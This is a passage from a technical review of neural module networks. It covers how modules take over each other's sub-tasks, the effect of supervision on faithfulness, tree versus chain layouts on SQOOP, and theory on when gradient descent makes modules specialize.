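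Pretraining `find` raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy. Isolating the words as well raised it to 0.47. The combined gain of 0.19 is larger than the sum of the gains from each change alone, 0.08 and 0.05. One plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches `find` to recognize objects, and isolated words then make it harder for the module to take over other steps during training on NLVR2.

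Even the best network was far below the ceiling of 0.89, but a low score does not always mean that one module has taken over another's work. Some of the remaining errors are ordinary failures of recognition. The average score for `find` was 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but only 0.29 on barbells, 0.22 on rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 on safety pins. Things like water and grass also scored poorly because they are hard to draw a box around. The `relocate` module, which moves from one object to a related one such as a dog's tongue, had to select boxes that covered only 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`.

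Subramanian and colleagues also did not vary how often particular objects, attributes or words occurred together. Their comparisons show that the design of one module can change what another learns, but not how much of the problem comes from correlational bias.

### Steps without a module

Without a `find-max-num` module, the text network has no separate step for choosing the longest touchdown, so `find[touchdown]` has to choose it, although that module is meant to select every touchdown. To test this, Subramanian and colleagues trained a version without the modules for sorting and comparison. In one passage, its `find` module missed a 2-yard touchdown run.

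The table gives the results on DROP, where a lower cross-entropy means more faithful modules.

| Network | Answer $F_1$ | Cross-entropy, all modules | Cross-entropy, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| No example programs, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
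| Example programs and module supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

Subramanian and colleagues write that removing the sorting and comparison modules made faithfulness deteriorate to 8.4 (lower is better). That score is worse than the 6.5 of the network that had module supervision, but better than the 11.2 of the network that had only example programs. The result therefore supports their conclusion only if the network without those modules also had module supervision.

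Other experiments provide better evidence that modules take over missing steps. Gupta and colleagues reported in 2019 that when they trained their network on questions requiring reasoning its modules could not express, training pushed the modules toward doing that reasoning anyway, and they became worse at their intended sub-tasks. The researchers therefore restricted training to questions the modules could handle.

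Bogin and colleagues observed the same effect in images. Their network had separate modules for the intersection and union of two sets of objects, and a general visual module for everything else. When they removed the intersection and union modules, the visual module took over their work. Accuracy on CLEVR barely changed, at 98.9%, but average accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 96.1% to 91.8%, again with large differences between runs. With only the visual module left, the network scored 99.0% on CLEVR but 83.8% on CLOSURE, with little difference between runs.

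A module can absorb a step even when another module exists to perform it. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, found that `find[field goal]` often returned only the longest field goal when the question asked for the longest, although `find-max-num` came next in the program. The answer was still correct, because the longest item in a set of one is that item:

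$$\max(\{\max(S)\}) = \max(S)$$

Filtering works the same way. Selecting the black dogs from a set that contains only black dogs changes nothing. In both cases, doing the step twice gives the same result as doing it once, so the loss on the answer doesn't penalize `find` for doing the step too early.

The `extract-answer` module in the table lets a program skip all the other steps by predicting the answer directly from BERT's encoding of the passage. This is useful for questions that the other modules can't handle. Adding it raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened the cross-entropy from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever a program uses `extract-answer` alone, the other modules receive no training, and BERT learns to do the reasoning internally.

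### Supervision with and without labels

To supervise modules on DROP, Subramanian and colleagues used a rule of thumb from Gupta and colleagues (2019). For a question about the longest or shortest touchdown, the rule finds every occurrence of "touchdown" in the passage and assumes that the number nearest each one is that touchdown's length. Together, these numbers serve as the correct output of `find-num`. A similar rule produces labels for `find-date`. The labels contain errors but need no human annotation.

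With these labels, the average cross-entropy of `find-num` and `find-date` fell from 13.0 to 7.6. `find` also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although it received no labels. This makes sense because `find-num` can return the lengths of all the touchdowns only if `find` first selects all of them. The answer score rose by only 0.4 points, so it barely reflected how much the modules had improved.

*Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu, 2023) supervised more of the modules. Aissa and colleagues trained a module network on GQA, where they could work out the correct output for many of the steps. During training, the next module received either the previous module's actual output or the correct one, chosen at random, and the correct one became less likely over time. An additional loss penalized differences between the modules' outputs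 and the correct ones. This method should discourage modules from adapting to each other's mistakes, but Aissa and colleagues judged the intermediate outputs only by looking at examples. Their modules also used word vectors from LXMERT, and these vectors can contain information about the rest of the question.

Gupta and colleagues found in 2021 that modules can become more faithful without any labels for their outputs. They paired questions that share a step. For example, "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both begin with `find[field goal]`, which should return the same result for both. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two outputs, training adds the penalty

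$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) + \text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

The sum runs over the words of the passage, and the penalty is zero only if the two outputs are identical. The outputs can differ because BERT encodes "field goal" differently in each question.

They also constructed new questions, such as "What were the field goals?", and paired them with the original ones. The network doesn't need to know the answers to these new questions. The next table shows how the results depended on which questions had such pairs:

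| Questions with pairs | Answer $F_1$, longest and shortest | Answer $F_1$, counting | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest and shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Consistency alone is not enough, because if only counting questions and questions about the longest field goal have pairs, `find` could satisfy the penalty by returning the longest field goal for both the original question and the constructed one. Adding pairs for questions about the shortest field goal prevents this, because `find` can't return the longest field goal for "What were the field goals?" in one pair and the shortest in another.

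On their full set of questions, pairing improved the cross-entropy of `find` from 14.3 to 4.4 and the overall score from 46.3 to 13.0. Both overall scores are higher than any individual module's, so they can't be averages over the modules, and they aren't comparable with the 11.2 and 6.5 that Subramanian and colleagues reported.

### Do faithful modules generalize better?

The NLVR2 experiment mentioned earlier, in which the least faithful network tended to generalize best, consisted of three tests. In one, the training programs had at most seven modules and the test programs had more. In another, the training programs used `filter` at most once and the test programs used it at least twice. In the third, no training program contained both `filter` and `with-relation` (which selects objects by their relation to others), but every test program did.

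Subramanian and colleagues compared Layer-count, Sum-count, and Graph-count, each with both isolated words and pretraining. Layer-count was the least faithful but did best, possibly because it doesn't depend on the earlier modules' outputs being correct. If it can recognize objects from their visual features, it can still reach the right count when `find` selects the wrong boxes.

The faithfulness scores can't confirm this explanation because they don't measure whether `count` uses the boxes it receives. A more direct test would be to edit those boxes and check whether the count changes to match, as *Breaking the Chain* does with rubrics.

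On DROP, by contrast, module supervision improved both faithfulness and generalization. The rise from 32.3 to 78.3 reported earlier comes from an experiment that trained the text network on questions requiring a maximum or a "greater than" comparison and tested it on questions requiring a minimum or a "less than" comparison. Subramanian and colleagues supplied ground-truth programs throughout.

If `find[touchdown]` has learned to return only the longest touchdown, that could explain why the difference was so large. This causes no errors during training, but when a test question asks for the shortest touchdown, `find-min-num` receives only the longest and returns it. `find-min-num` has no weights apart from those of `find-num`, so it can't make up for the missing touchdowns the way Layer-count might make up for missing boxes.

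The split also creates a correlational bias, because every sorting step in training takes the maximum. But both networks trained on the same biased questions, so the comparison measures the effect of the supervision, not the bias.

Gupta and colleagues obtained similar results in 2021 with paired questions instead of labels. When the network had ground-truth programs, pairing raised the answer score from 42.1 to 54.7 on questions that combined addition or subtraction with other steps in new ways. On questions that took a maximum or minimum after a filter, such as "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?", it raised the score from 59.7 to 71.5. When the network generated its own programs, the scores rose from 29.5 to 47.2 and from 55.6 to 62.3. More faithful modules therefore helped in both settings, but mistakes in the generated programs still lowered the scores by 7.5 and 9.2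 points.

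## How connections between modules matter when object words are correlated

Subramanian and colleagues compared module designs without varying how often particular words occurred together. Bahdanau and colleagues had varied this two years earlier in SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs). They also changed how the modules were connected without changing the modules themselves.

### The SQOOP dataset

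Each SQOOP image is 64 × 64 pixels and contains five letters or digits in random positions. A question has the form "X relation Y", such as "A left of B", and the answer is yes or no. There are 36 objects and four relations (left of, right of, above and below). X and Y must be different, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

For each X, Bahdanau and colleagues randomly chose $k$ partners. The training questions pair X only with those partners, in all four relations, and the test questions use the remaining pairs. In the hardest version, $k$ is 1, which leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing. If A's only partner is B, every training question that starts with A ends with B, so the word X predicts the word Y. Y doesn't always predict X, because two objects can have the same partner. In the control version, $k$ is 35, and training includes every pair.

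All versions have about a million training examples, so the hardest one has almost 7,000 images per question. A network that fails on it was trained on plenty of images but too few word pairs.

The images also make guessing difficult. If the answer to "A left of B" is no, the image still contains both A and B. It also contains another object that A is left of, and another that is left of B. Finding only one of the two letters is therefore not enough. (D'Amario and colleagues later made a more biased version in which each image contains only the two objects in the question.)

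### Trees and chains

The module network has one module for each word of the question. Suppose A's only partner in training was B, and the test question is "A left of C". A tree connects the modules like this:

`left-of(find[A], find[C])`

A chain puts them in a row:

`left-of(find[C](find[A]))`

Bahdanau and colleagues also tried a chain with shortcuts, in which every module receives the encoded image as a second input.

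| Module | Receives in a tree | Receives in a chain | Receives in a chain with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find[A]` | Image | Image | Image |
| `find[C]` | Image | Output of `find[A]` | Output of `find[A]`, image |
| `left-of` | Outputs of `find[A]` and `find[C]` | Output of `find[C]` | Output of `find[C]`, image |

The tree solved even the hardest version almost perfectly, with both Find and Residual modules. The chain scored barely above chance on that version, and it still did badly when each object had 18 partners. The chain with shortcuts scored between the two.

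The chain learned the task without difficulty when training included every pair, so its failure isn't due to a lack of capacity. The failure more likely comes from what `find[A]` learns to pass on, since the later modules in a chain receive information about the image only through `find[A]`. In training the other letter is always B, so `find[A]` can discard every letter except A and B. When the question is about C, `find[A]` may already have discarded C's position. Another problem is that `find[C]` has never received the output of `find[A]` before.

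In a tree, `find[C]` receives the image directly, whatever the other word is. But a shortcut is still possible. Since A predicts B, `find[A]` could locate both letters, and `left-of` could ignore the other module's output. This would fit the training data perfectly but fail on "A left of C". The tree's accuracy on held-out pairs shows that training did not lead to this shortcut.

Shortcuts let `find[C]` look for C directly in the image, which may be why they help so much. But `find[C]` must still extract the position of A from an unfamiliar input and include it in its output.

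Bahdanau and colleagues also checked whether five chains trained on the hardest version gave the same answers to the test questions. The chains agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If yes and no are equally common, two chains agreed on about 52.5% of the questions on average, compared with 50% by chance.

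The shape modules trained on CLEVR-CoGenT seemed to make a consistent mistake, swapping cubes and cylinders. The chains had no such mistake in common. `find[A]` could still have learned to look for B. B appears in fewer than a tenth of the test images for "A left of C", and in the rest a network that relied on B would have nothing to find, so different runs could easily give different answers.

### Networks without modules

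The modules in both the tree and the chains take the question's words directly, while many other networks first encode the whole question into one list of numbers. Since the chains fail, taking the words directly can't alone explain the tree's success.

FiLM and MAC, the two best networks without separate modules, had error rates below 1% when training included every pair of objects. When each object appeared with only one partner in training, FiLM's error rate was 34.73% and MAC's was 13.67%, compared with 50% for guessing. MAC's error rate varied greatly between runs. It was about 0.5% in three of the 15 runs, and in those runs one of MAC's steps seemed to focus on the word X and another on Y.

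MAC's error appeared to fall as it was given more steps, from 28.67% with one step to 13.67% with the usual 12 and 9.11% with 24. Extra steps may make it more likely that at least one focuses on each word. Doubling the size of MAC's internal representation reduced the error to 4.62%. Each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied a lot, so Bahdanau and colleagues did not consider the gap between MAC and the tree significantly smaller.

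More recent networks haven't closed this gap either. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) tested SyncNet, whose modules have no assigned sub-tasks and learn when to exchange information. On held-out pairs, its error was 27.1% with one partner per object, 18.9% with two and 3.7% with four. SyncNet did better than the other networks they tested, including FiLM, in all three settings. But MAC, which they did not test, had lower error in 2018 with one and two partners, although the training procedures differ.

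### Learning the connections

The tree works because someone who understood the task chose it. To find out whether a network could discover it, Bahdanau and colleagues let training choose between the tree and the chain. The network runs the same modules in both arrangements and mixes the answers:

$$P = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that the tree and the chain assign to the correct answer, and $p$ is the learned probability of the tree. The table shows $p$ after training and the error on held-out pairs, averaged over five runs.

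| Modules | Starting $p$ | Final $p$, one partner | Error, one partner | Final $p$, 18 partners | Error, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% | 0.59 | 3.99% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% | 0.99 | 0.19% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% | 1.00 | 0.12% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.54% | 0.02 | 5.11% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.78% | 1.00 | 0.17% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41% | 1.00 | 0.11% |

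The starting probability of the tree made the most difference. Networks that started at 0.9 always kept the tree. Those that started at 0.1 usually kept the chain, but three of the five Residual runs with 18 partners switched to the tree.

The training objective helps to explain this. The pressure to change $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial p} = \frac{a - b}{P}$$

On the training pairs, a chain can learn to answer as well as a tree. Once it does, $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1 and the pressure almost disappears, even though the two give very different answers on held-out pairs. The outcome then depends on which arrangement learns faster, and this depends partly on the starting probability. At $p = 0.1$, an improvement in the chain's answers raises $P$ nine times as much as an equal improvement in the tree's, so training mostly adapts the modules to the chain.

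The right arrangement would also rarely start with a probability as high as 0.1 in harder tasks because, as Bahdanau and colleagues point out, the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially.

With one partner per object (second row of the table), the Residual network's training never converged on either arrangement, tree or chain, yet its error was only 1.64%. To find out why, Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two arrangements separately. The network answered correctly about 99% of the time with the tree and about 60% with the chain.

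When the tree is slightly more probable than the chain, it can outvote it. Suppose the tree gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 and the chain gives it only 0.10. With $p = 0.56$, the mixture gives it

$$0.56 \times 0.98 + 0.44 \times 0.10 \approx 0.59$$

The network answers correctly, but without much confidence. If $p$ had ended at 0.44, the result would have been about 0.49 and the answer would have been wrong. The low confidence doesn't affect the error rate, but it raises the average loss on test questions, which was 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the network that started at 0.9.

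This case is also good evidence that a module's usefulness depends on how it is connected to other modules. The tree and the chain used modules with identical weights, but the modules worked on new pairs in one arrangement and mostly failed in the other.

Networks of Find modules that started with even odds of using the tree layout learned to use it, and they made under 1% errors even on the hardest version. Willems and colleagues therefore go too far when they summarize these experiments as showing that learning either the connections or the assignment of words fails.

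### Learning which words each module receives

In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree and let training decide which words each module should use. Module $m$ receives a weighted average of the vectors for the three words:

$$\gamma_m = \alpha_{m,X}\,e_X + \alpha_{m,R}\,e_R + \alpha_{m,Y}\,e_Y$$

$R$ is the relation word, and each module's three weights add up to 1. The weights depend only on a word's place in the question, so they are the same for every question. Ideally, module 1 would put all its weight on $X$, module 2 on $Y$ and module 3 on $R$. The table compares the errors on held-out pairs with MAC's, because MAC also learns which words to use at each step.

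| Partners per object | Tree with learned word weights | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.19% | 13.67% |
| 2 | 2.82% | 9.21% |
| 18 | 0.16% | 0.53% |

A second partner made a surprisingly large difference. With two partners, nine of the tree's ten runs were almost perfect and the other had a 26% error rate, while only one of MAC's ten runs succeeded.

When each word has only one partner, training does little to make the modules divide the words properly. If A always comes with B, a module that receives only the word A can also look for B. If A has two partners, such as B and D, the word A no longer determines which one the question is about, so at least one module has to use the word Y.

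To measure how well the two object modules divide X and Y between them, Bahdanau and colleagues defined an attention-quality score:

$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X, Y\}}\ \max_{m \in \{1, 2\}}\ \frac{\alpha_{m,w}}{1 - \alpha_{m,R}}$$

The fraction is the share of a module's attention that goes to word $w$, leaving aside what it gives to the relation word. For each object word, the score takes the module that concentrates on it most, and then keeps the lower of the two results. Suppose the weights are:

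| | X | R | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Module 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For X, the shares are 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 in module 1 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in module 2, so the higher share is 0.86. For Y, they are 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the higher share is 0.6. The score is the lower of 0.86 and 0.6, which is 0.6. A perfect division scores 1. The score is 0 if both modules ignore Y, and at most 0.5 if they divide their attention in the same way.

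With one partner per object, most runs that generalized well had a high score. With two partners, many runs generalized well with a score of only about 0.6. More varied questions therefore made a clean division of the words less important.

MAC's scores followed a similar pattern, and every run that generalized perfectly had a score close to 1. But when Bahdanau and colleagues forced half of MAC's steps to use X and the other half to use Y, it did worse than in its successful unconstrained runs. Attending to the right words was therefore not enough for MAC, although it was for the tree.

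### What the modules compute

Bahdanau and colleagues designed the tree with the idea that the object modules might learn to locate objects, and the relation module might learn to compare locations regardless of which objects they belong to. They did not compare the modules' outputs with the true positions of the letters, so the evidence that the modules learned these roles comes from the connections, the word attention and the accuracy on held-out pairs.

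If the tree answers questions about A and any other object correctly, the output of `find[A]` must work in combinations that never occurred in training. But that output could still differ from what the module's name suggests.

In typical successful runs with learned word weights, the object modules also put a lot of weight on the relation word. For "A left of C", `find[A]` could then mark the area to the right of A instead of A itself, and `left-of` would only have to check whether C is in that area. This would be another case of one module doing part of another's sub-task. The SQOOP test couldn't detect it, because training includes every object with all four relations and only the pairs of objects are new in the test.

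Willems and colleagues' tests of SyncNet have a similar limitation. When they changed which module received which region of the image, accuracy on the hardest version fell to chance. This shows that the modules were not interchangeable, but not what any of them computed.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks on only part of the domain of a function of two inputs. A network with separate blocks in its first hidden layer learned the function across the whole domain, and each block's output matched one component of the function, up to a scale factor and an added constant. A fully connected network could represent the same solution, but it generalized much worse. In this much simpler problem, which involved no images or language, restricting the connections led the blocks to learn the intended parts.

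### Learned programs for longer questions

SQOOP offers only two or three ways to connect three modules. CLEVR questions need much longer programs, and the steps of those programs are correlated in the training data. For example, phrases such as "the same size as the red block" never occur in CLEVR questions that join two descriptions with "or". Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) built the CLOSURE dataset from such missing combinations.

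A program generator was trained on all 700,000 ground-truth programs in CLEVR, and its programs were compared with ground-truth ones at test time. The table gives the accuracy when phrases like "same size as" occur in three new contexts. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* has no learned modules that could fail. Tensor-NMN uses the generic modules of Johnson and colleagues, while Vector-NMN's modules pass on a single vector instead of a feature map.

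| New context | *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, learned programs | Vector-NMN, learned programs | Vector-NMN, ground-truth programs | Tensor-NMN, ground-truth programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined by "and" | 33.3% | 32.5% | 86.3% | 64.9% |
| Joined by "or" | 69.5% | 64.9% | 91.5% | 44.8% |
| Comparing two objects | 96.1% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 90.7% |

The program generator caused most of the errors with "and" and "or" in the first two systems. Tensor-NMN failed even with correct programs, although similar modules had solved SQOOP when arranged in a tree. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues did not establish why. One possible reason is that a SQOOP tree always has the same shape, so `left-of` always receives the outputs of two `find` modules, whereas CLOSURE gives modules the outputs of steps they never followed in training.

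The program generator's starting probabilities also affected accuracy here. When the researchers added 36 training questions of each new type without their programs, the generator had to search for programs that gave the right answers. The search succeeded for six of the seven types. For "and", the correct program usually had such a low starting probability that the search never reached it, and Vector-NMN's accuracy was only 40.8%. Supplying the programs raised it to 87.8%.

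In *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) try to make the generator's programs more regular. They first train the generator and the modules together, then have the generator write programs for a sample of questions. A new generator learns to imitate these programs for a limited number of steps, and the cycle repeats. Regular patterns are quicker to learn than arbitrary ones, so they should be copied more reliably.

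On a version of SHAPES that tests new types of question, this raised the accuracy of the best design from 60.5% to 85.8% with 20 ground-truth programs, and from 69.2% to 97.1% with 135. The results on CLOSURE were less consistent. With 100 ground-truth programs, Vector-NMN's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.3% on one type of "or" question but fell from 40.0% to 33.5% on "and" questions, with large differences between runs.

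The network of Bogin and colleagues, which did well on CLOSURE, learned its structure from answers alone. It computes a result for every way of splitting a phrase in two, then averages the results using learned weights. Every structure it can learn is a tree, so it doesn't have to learn to use trees rather than chains.

Bogin and colleagues also tested this design on arithmetic with a built-in bias. At three positions in each expression, training used only one operator, such as "+", and the test used the other, "×". A transformer scored 100% on expressions without this change. On expressions with it, the transformer scored 2.9% and the tree-based network scored 98.4%. On CLOSURE, 9 of the 25 errors they examined came from the predicted tree, where the network had spread its weight over more than one way of splitting a phrase.

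## When gradient descent makes a module specialize

Gradient descent trained both the modules of the SQOOP tree, which work on pairs of objects that never occurred together in training, and the shape modules for CLEVR-CoGenT, which rely on colour. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies when a module specializes, using networks simple enough that the whole course of training can be calculated.

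### A dataset with two ways to get the answer

Each example in the dataset has $n_x$ features, each with a value of +1 or −1, such as large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. These features are compositional, meaning that different examples share them. With three features there are 2³ = 8 examples, one for each combination.

Each example also has a non-compositional part that identifies it. This part of the input consists of $k_x$ copies of a feature whose value is $r$ for that example and 0 for all others. The output contains $n_y$ of the shared features and $k_y$ copies of the identifying feature.

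A network that has to output an object's colour can therefore copy the colour feature or memorize which colour goes with each tag. Both methods fit every training example, but only copying works for an object with an unfamiliar tag. The tag is a more extreme shortcut than colour is for `find[cube]`, because it identifies one example while many objects share a colour.

Copying also takes much less data to learn. Three examples determine a linear map from three shared features, as long as no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. Three examples chosen at random from the eight meet this condition 57% of the time. Four include three that meet it 91% of the time, and five always do. A map that includes the tags needs all eight examples. When Jarvis and colleagues trained a network on three of the eight, it generalized to the other five if the data contained only shared features.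 When they added tags, it generalized poorly even on the shared outputs.

### Singular values and the learning curve

The networks have one hidden layer and no ReLU or other nonlinearity, so they compute $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$ (the superscripts number the layers). After training, the two weight matrices amount to a single matrix. To describe how this matrix develops, Jarvis and colleagues split it into independent patterns:

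$$M = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^T$$

Each $v_\alpha$ is a pattern in the input, $u_\alpha$ is the output pattern it produces, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the connection. For example, the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1). Its two patterns are "both inputs equal", with strength 3, and "inputs opposite", with strength 1.

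The training data has such patterns too. Let $\lambda_\alpha$ be the strength of pattern $\alpha$ in the correlations between inputs and outputs, and $\delta_\alpha$ its strength in the correlations among the inputs. If training starts from small random weights, the strength of the pattern in the network after $t$ passes through the data is

$$\pi_\alpha(t) = \frac{\pi_\alpha^{\text{end}}}{1 + \left(\pi_\alpha^{\text{end}}/\pi_0 - 1\right)e^{-2\lambda_\alpha t/\tau}}$$

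Here $\pi_0$ is the initial strength, $\pi_\alpha^{\text{end}} = \lambda_\alpha/\delta_\alpha$ is the final strength, and $\tau$ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The strength stays small for a while, then rises quickly and levels off. A larger $\lambda_\alpha$ makes the strength rise sooner.

In one of their datasets, the input has three shared features and three copies of the input tag, and the output has one shared feature and one tag. The values of $\lambda$ are then 1.24, 0.41 and 0.22. The pattern that produces the shared output has the largest value, so the network learns it about three times as fast as the next one, but this pattern also contains the tags.

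### Three ways to divide the network

A dense network, in which everything shares one hidden layer, always mixes the two parts. Whenever an object is red, the tag of some red object is also on, so the colour feature and the tags form a single input pattern with a single strength. Gradient descent strengthens the whole pattern, so the weights from the tags grow along with the weight from the colour. Jarvis and colleagues prove this for every dataset of this form. In simulations, four other learning rules changed the speed of learning but led to the same result.

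They then separated the outputs. One module produces the shared features and another produces the tags, but both still receive the whole input. The module for the shared features no longer has to learn anything about output tags. Its input still contains the colour and the tags together, however, so it uses both. The appendix gives the sum of its squared weights from each part of the input:

$$\text{from the tags: } \frac{a}{a+b}\,n_y\pi_1^2 \qquad \text{from the shared features: } \frac{b}{a+b}\,n_y\pi_1^2$$

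Here $a = k_x r^2$, $b = 2^{n_x}$, and $\pi_1$ is the strength of the pattern that combines the tags with the shared features. Dividing one sum by the other gives the ratio of unwanted to wanted dependence, $a/b$. With three shared features, three copies of the tag and $r = 1$, this ratio is $3/8$.

The trained module multiplies the colour feature by 8/11 and gets another 1/11 from each of the three copies of the tag. These add up to 1, so the answer is right on every training example, but for an object with an unfamiliar tag the output would be about 0.73. Gradient descent reaches this mixture because it starts from small weights and finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum would be 1 if the module used the colour alone, but it is about 0.73 for the mixture (64/121 for the colour plus 24/121 for the tags).

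The next table shows how the ratio changes with the number of shared features and the strength of the tags, always with three copies of the tag.

| Shared features | Examples | Tag strength $r$ | Unwanted to wanted | Part of the output that comes from tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 : 8 | 27% |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 3 : 16 | 16% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3 : 32 | 9% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 12 : 8 | 60% |

Each additional feature doubles the number of examples and halves the ratio. Because a tag helps with only one example and the colour feature helps with all of them, tags matter less as the dataset grows, but the dependence on them never reaches zero.

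The dense network has exactly the same ratio. In fact, the equations give the same final weights into the shared outputs for both networks, so separating the outputs does nothing to reduce the module's dependence on tags. What it changes is the course of learning, because progress on the shared outputs no longer brings progress on the tag outputs. (The main text also states that the separation stops the tag outputs from depending on the shared features, but the appendix gives a dependence above zero.)

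Finally, Jarvis and colleagues separated the inputs as well, so that one module receives only the shared features and produces only the shared outputs. That module doesn't depend on tags at all and specializes completely. This is true almost by construction, because a module can't use an input it doesn't receive. The negative results are more informative, since they show that gradient descent doesn't remove the unwanted dependence by itself.

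### How much a small dependence matters

A module fails this standard if it depends on the tags at all, whether the ratio is 3 to 8 or 3 to 8,000. Its answers may still be right. An output of 0.73 is positive, so a later step that only has to distinguish red (+1) from blue (−1) would still classify it as red.

Suppose a test gives a red object the tag of a blue one. If the ratio of $k_x r^2$ to $2^{n_x}$ is 3 to 8, the output is 8/11 − 3/11 = 5/11, which is still positive. If the ratio is 12 to 8, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the answer is wrong. The tag outweighs the color once $k_x r^2$ is larger than $2^{n_x}$. A module can thus depend on the wrong feature without making mistakes on held-out combinations, but a strong enough bias reverses its answers, much as Condition B reversed the names of cubes and cylinders.

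Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, found similar effects in a broader class of models. They studied kernel models, which pass the input through a fixed, possibly nonlinear transformation and train only the final weights. One task is to add the values of two symbols. Training includes every pair in which at least one symbol belongs to a set of $p$ symbols. On the remaining pairs, if the values are balanced around zero, the model returns the correct sum multiplied by

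$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

$S$ measures how strongly the transformation represents individual symbols rather than whole pairs, and is at most 1/2. If $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, $m$ is 2/3, so the model returns 4 when the sum should be 6. The model has memorized part of each training answer as a property of the pair, so that part is missing for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pictures of the symbols also gave sums that were too small, and the error shrank as $p$ grew.

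Another of their tasks contains a correlational bias. A context cue indicates which of two images gives the correct category. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case in which the first image indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. The cue alone predicts the right category in two thirds of the training examples and the wrong one in every held-out case. All three kinds of deep network scored below chance on the held-out cases. When training left out fewer combinations, so that the cue was right only 9/16 of the time, they scored above chance. The networks therefore followed the cue only when it was more strongly correlated with the category.

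### Three-digit numbers and a red Ferrari

Jarvis and colleagues tested their theory on images of three handwritten digits placed side by side to form a number from 0 to 999. The network had to label each digit separately (the compositional output) and the whole number as one of 1,000 classes (the non-compositional output). They compared a dense convolutional network with a split one, which had two parallel sets of layers. Each set had half as many filters and predicted one of the two kinds of label.

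Over ten runs, the split network's error on the separate digits fell almost to zero on both training and test images. The dense network did equally well on these labels at first but ended up generalizing far worse. As it learned to label whole numbers, its shared hidden layers became less suitable for recognizing digits in new combinations. Neither network could label whole numbers in the test images, which is unsurprising because those numbers had rarely occurred in training.

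The experiment shows that an unrelated task can damage, through shared layers, what a module learns. But both halves of the split network received the whole image, so only the outputs were separate. The theory predicts that a module with access to the whole image keeps its unwanted dependence, yet this one generalized almost perfectly. One likely reason is that the images contain no tag. The pixels of the other two digits reveal something about the whole number, but not which digit comes first.

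Jarvis and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a module network in which one module should learn to identify red, but many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris with the company's logo. The module may learn to detect the logo instead. Or, if images containing red often have the answer "car", it may learn to detect typical features of cars. When a later question asks for a red ball, the module responds to the wrong features. They did not test this example, but the shape modules trained on CLEVR-CoGenT made the same kind of mistake.

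### Why the SQOOP tree can succeed

The linear theory assumes that someone has sorted the inputs into wanted and unwanted features before training. Pixels can't be sorted this way, because the same pixels show both a cube's shape and its colour. Giving groups of modules their own image encoders doesn't change this, since each encoder still receives the whole image.

The theory also requires shared features and tags to be separated exactly. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the module for shared features behaves like a dense network if even one block of tags is among its outputs. Béna and Goodman's nonlinear networks likewise specialized only when very few connections joined each network's two halves.

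The SQOOP tree seems to contradict this, because `find[A]` receives the whole image, including the other objects, and still works in new pairs. The fixed tree needed no strong regularizers (additional training objectives) to specialize, although Jarvis and colleagues cite SQOOP as evidence that modules need them. Their claim may be true of some networks that had to learn their connections or word weights.

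The two datasets differ in what the extra input predicts. In the linear dataset, the tag predicts the right answer as reliably as the colour does, so gradient descent divides the weight between them. In SQOOP, nothing else in the image indicates where A is. If A's only partner is B, then B is always in the image too, but its position is random, and finding B alone isn't enough to answer the question. So `find[A]` has an unwanted input, but it can't use that input as a substitute for finding A.

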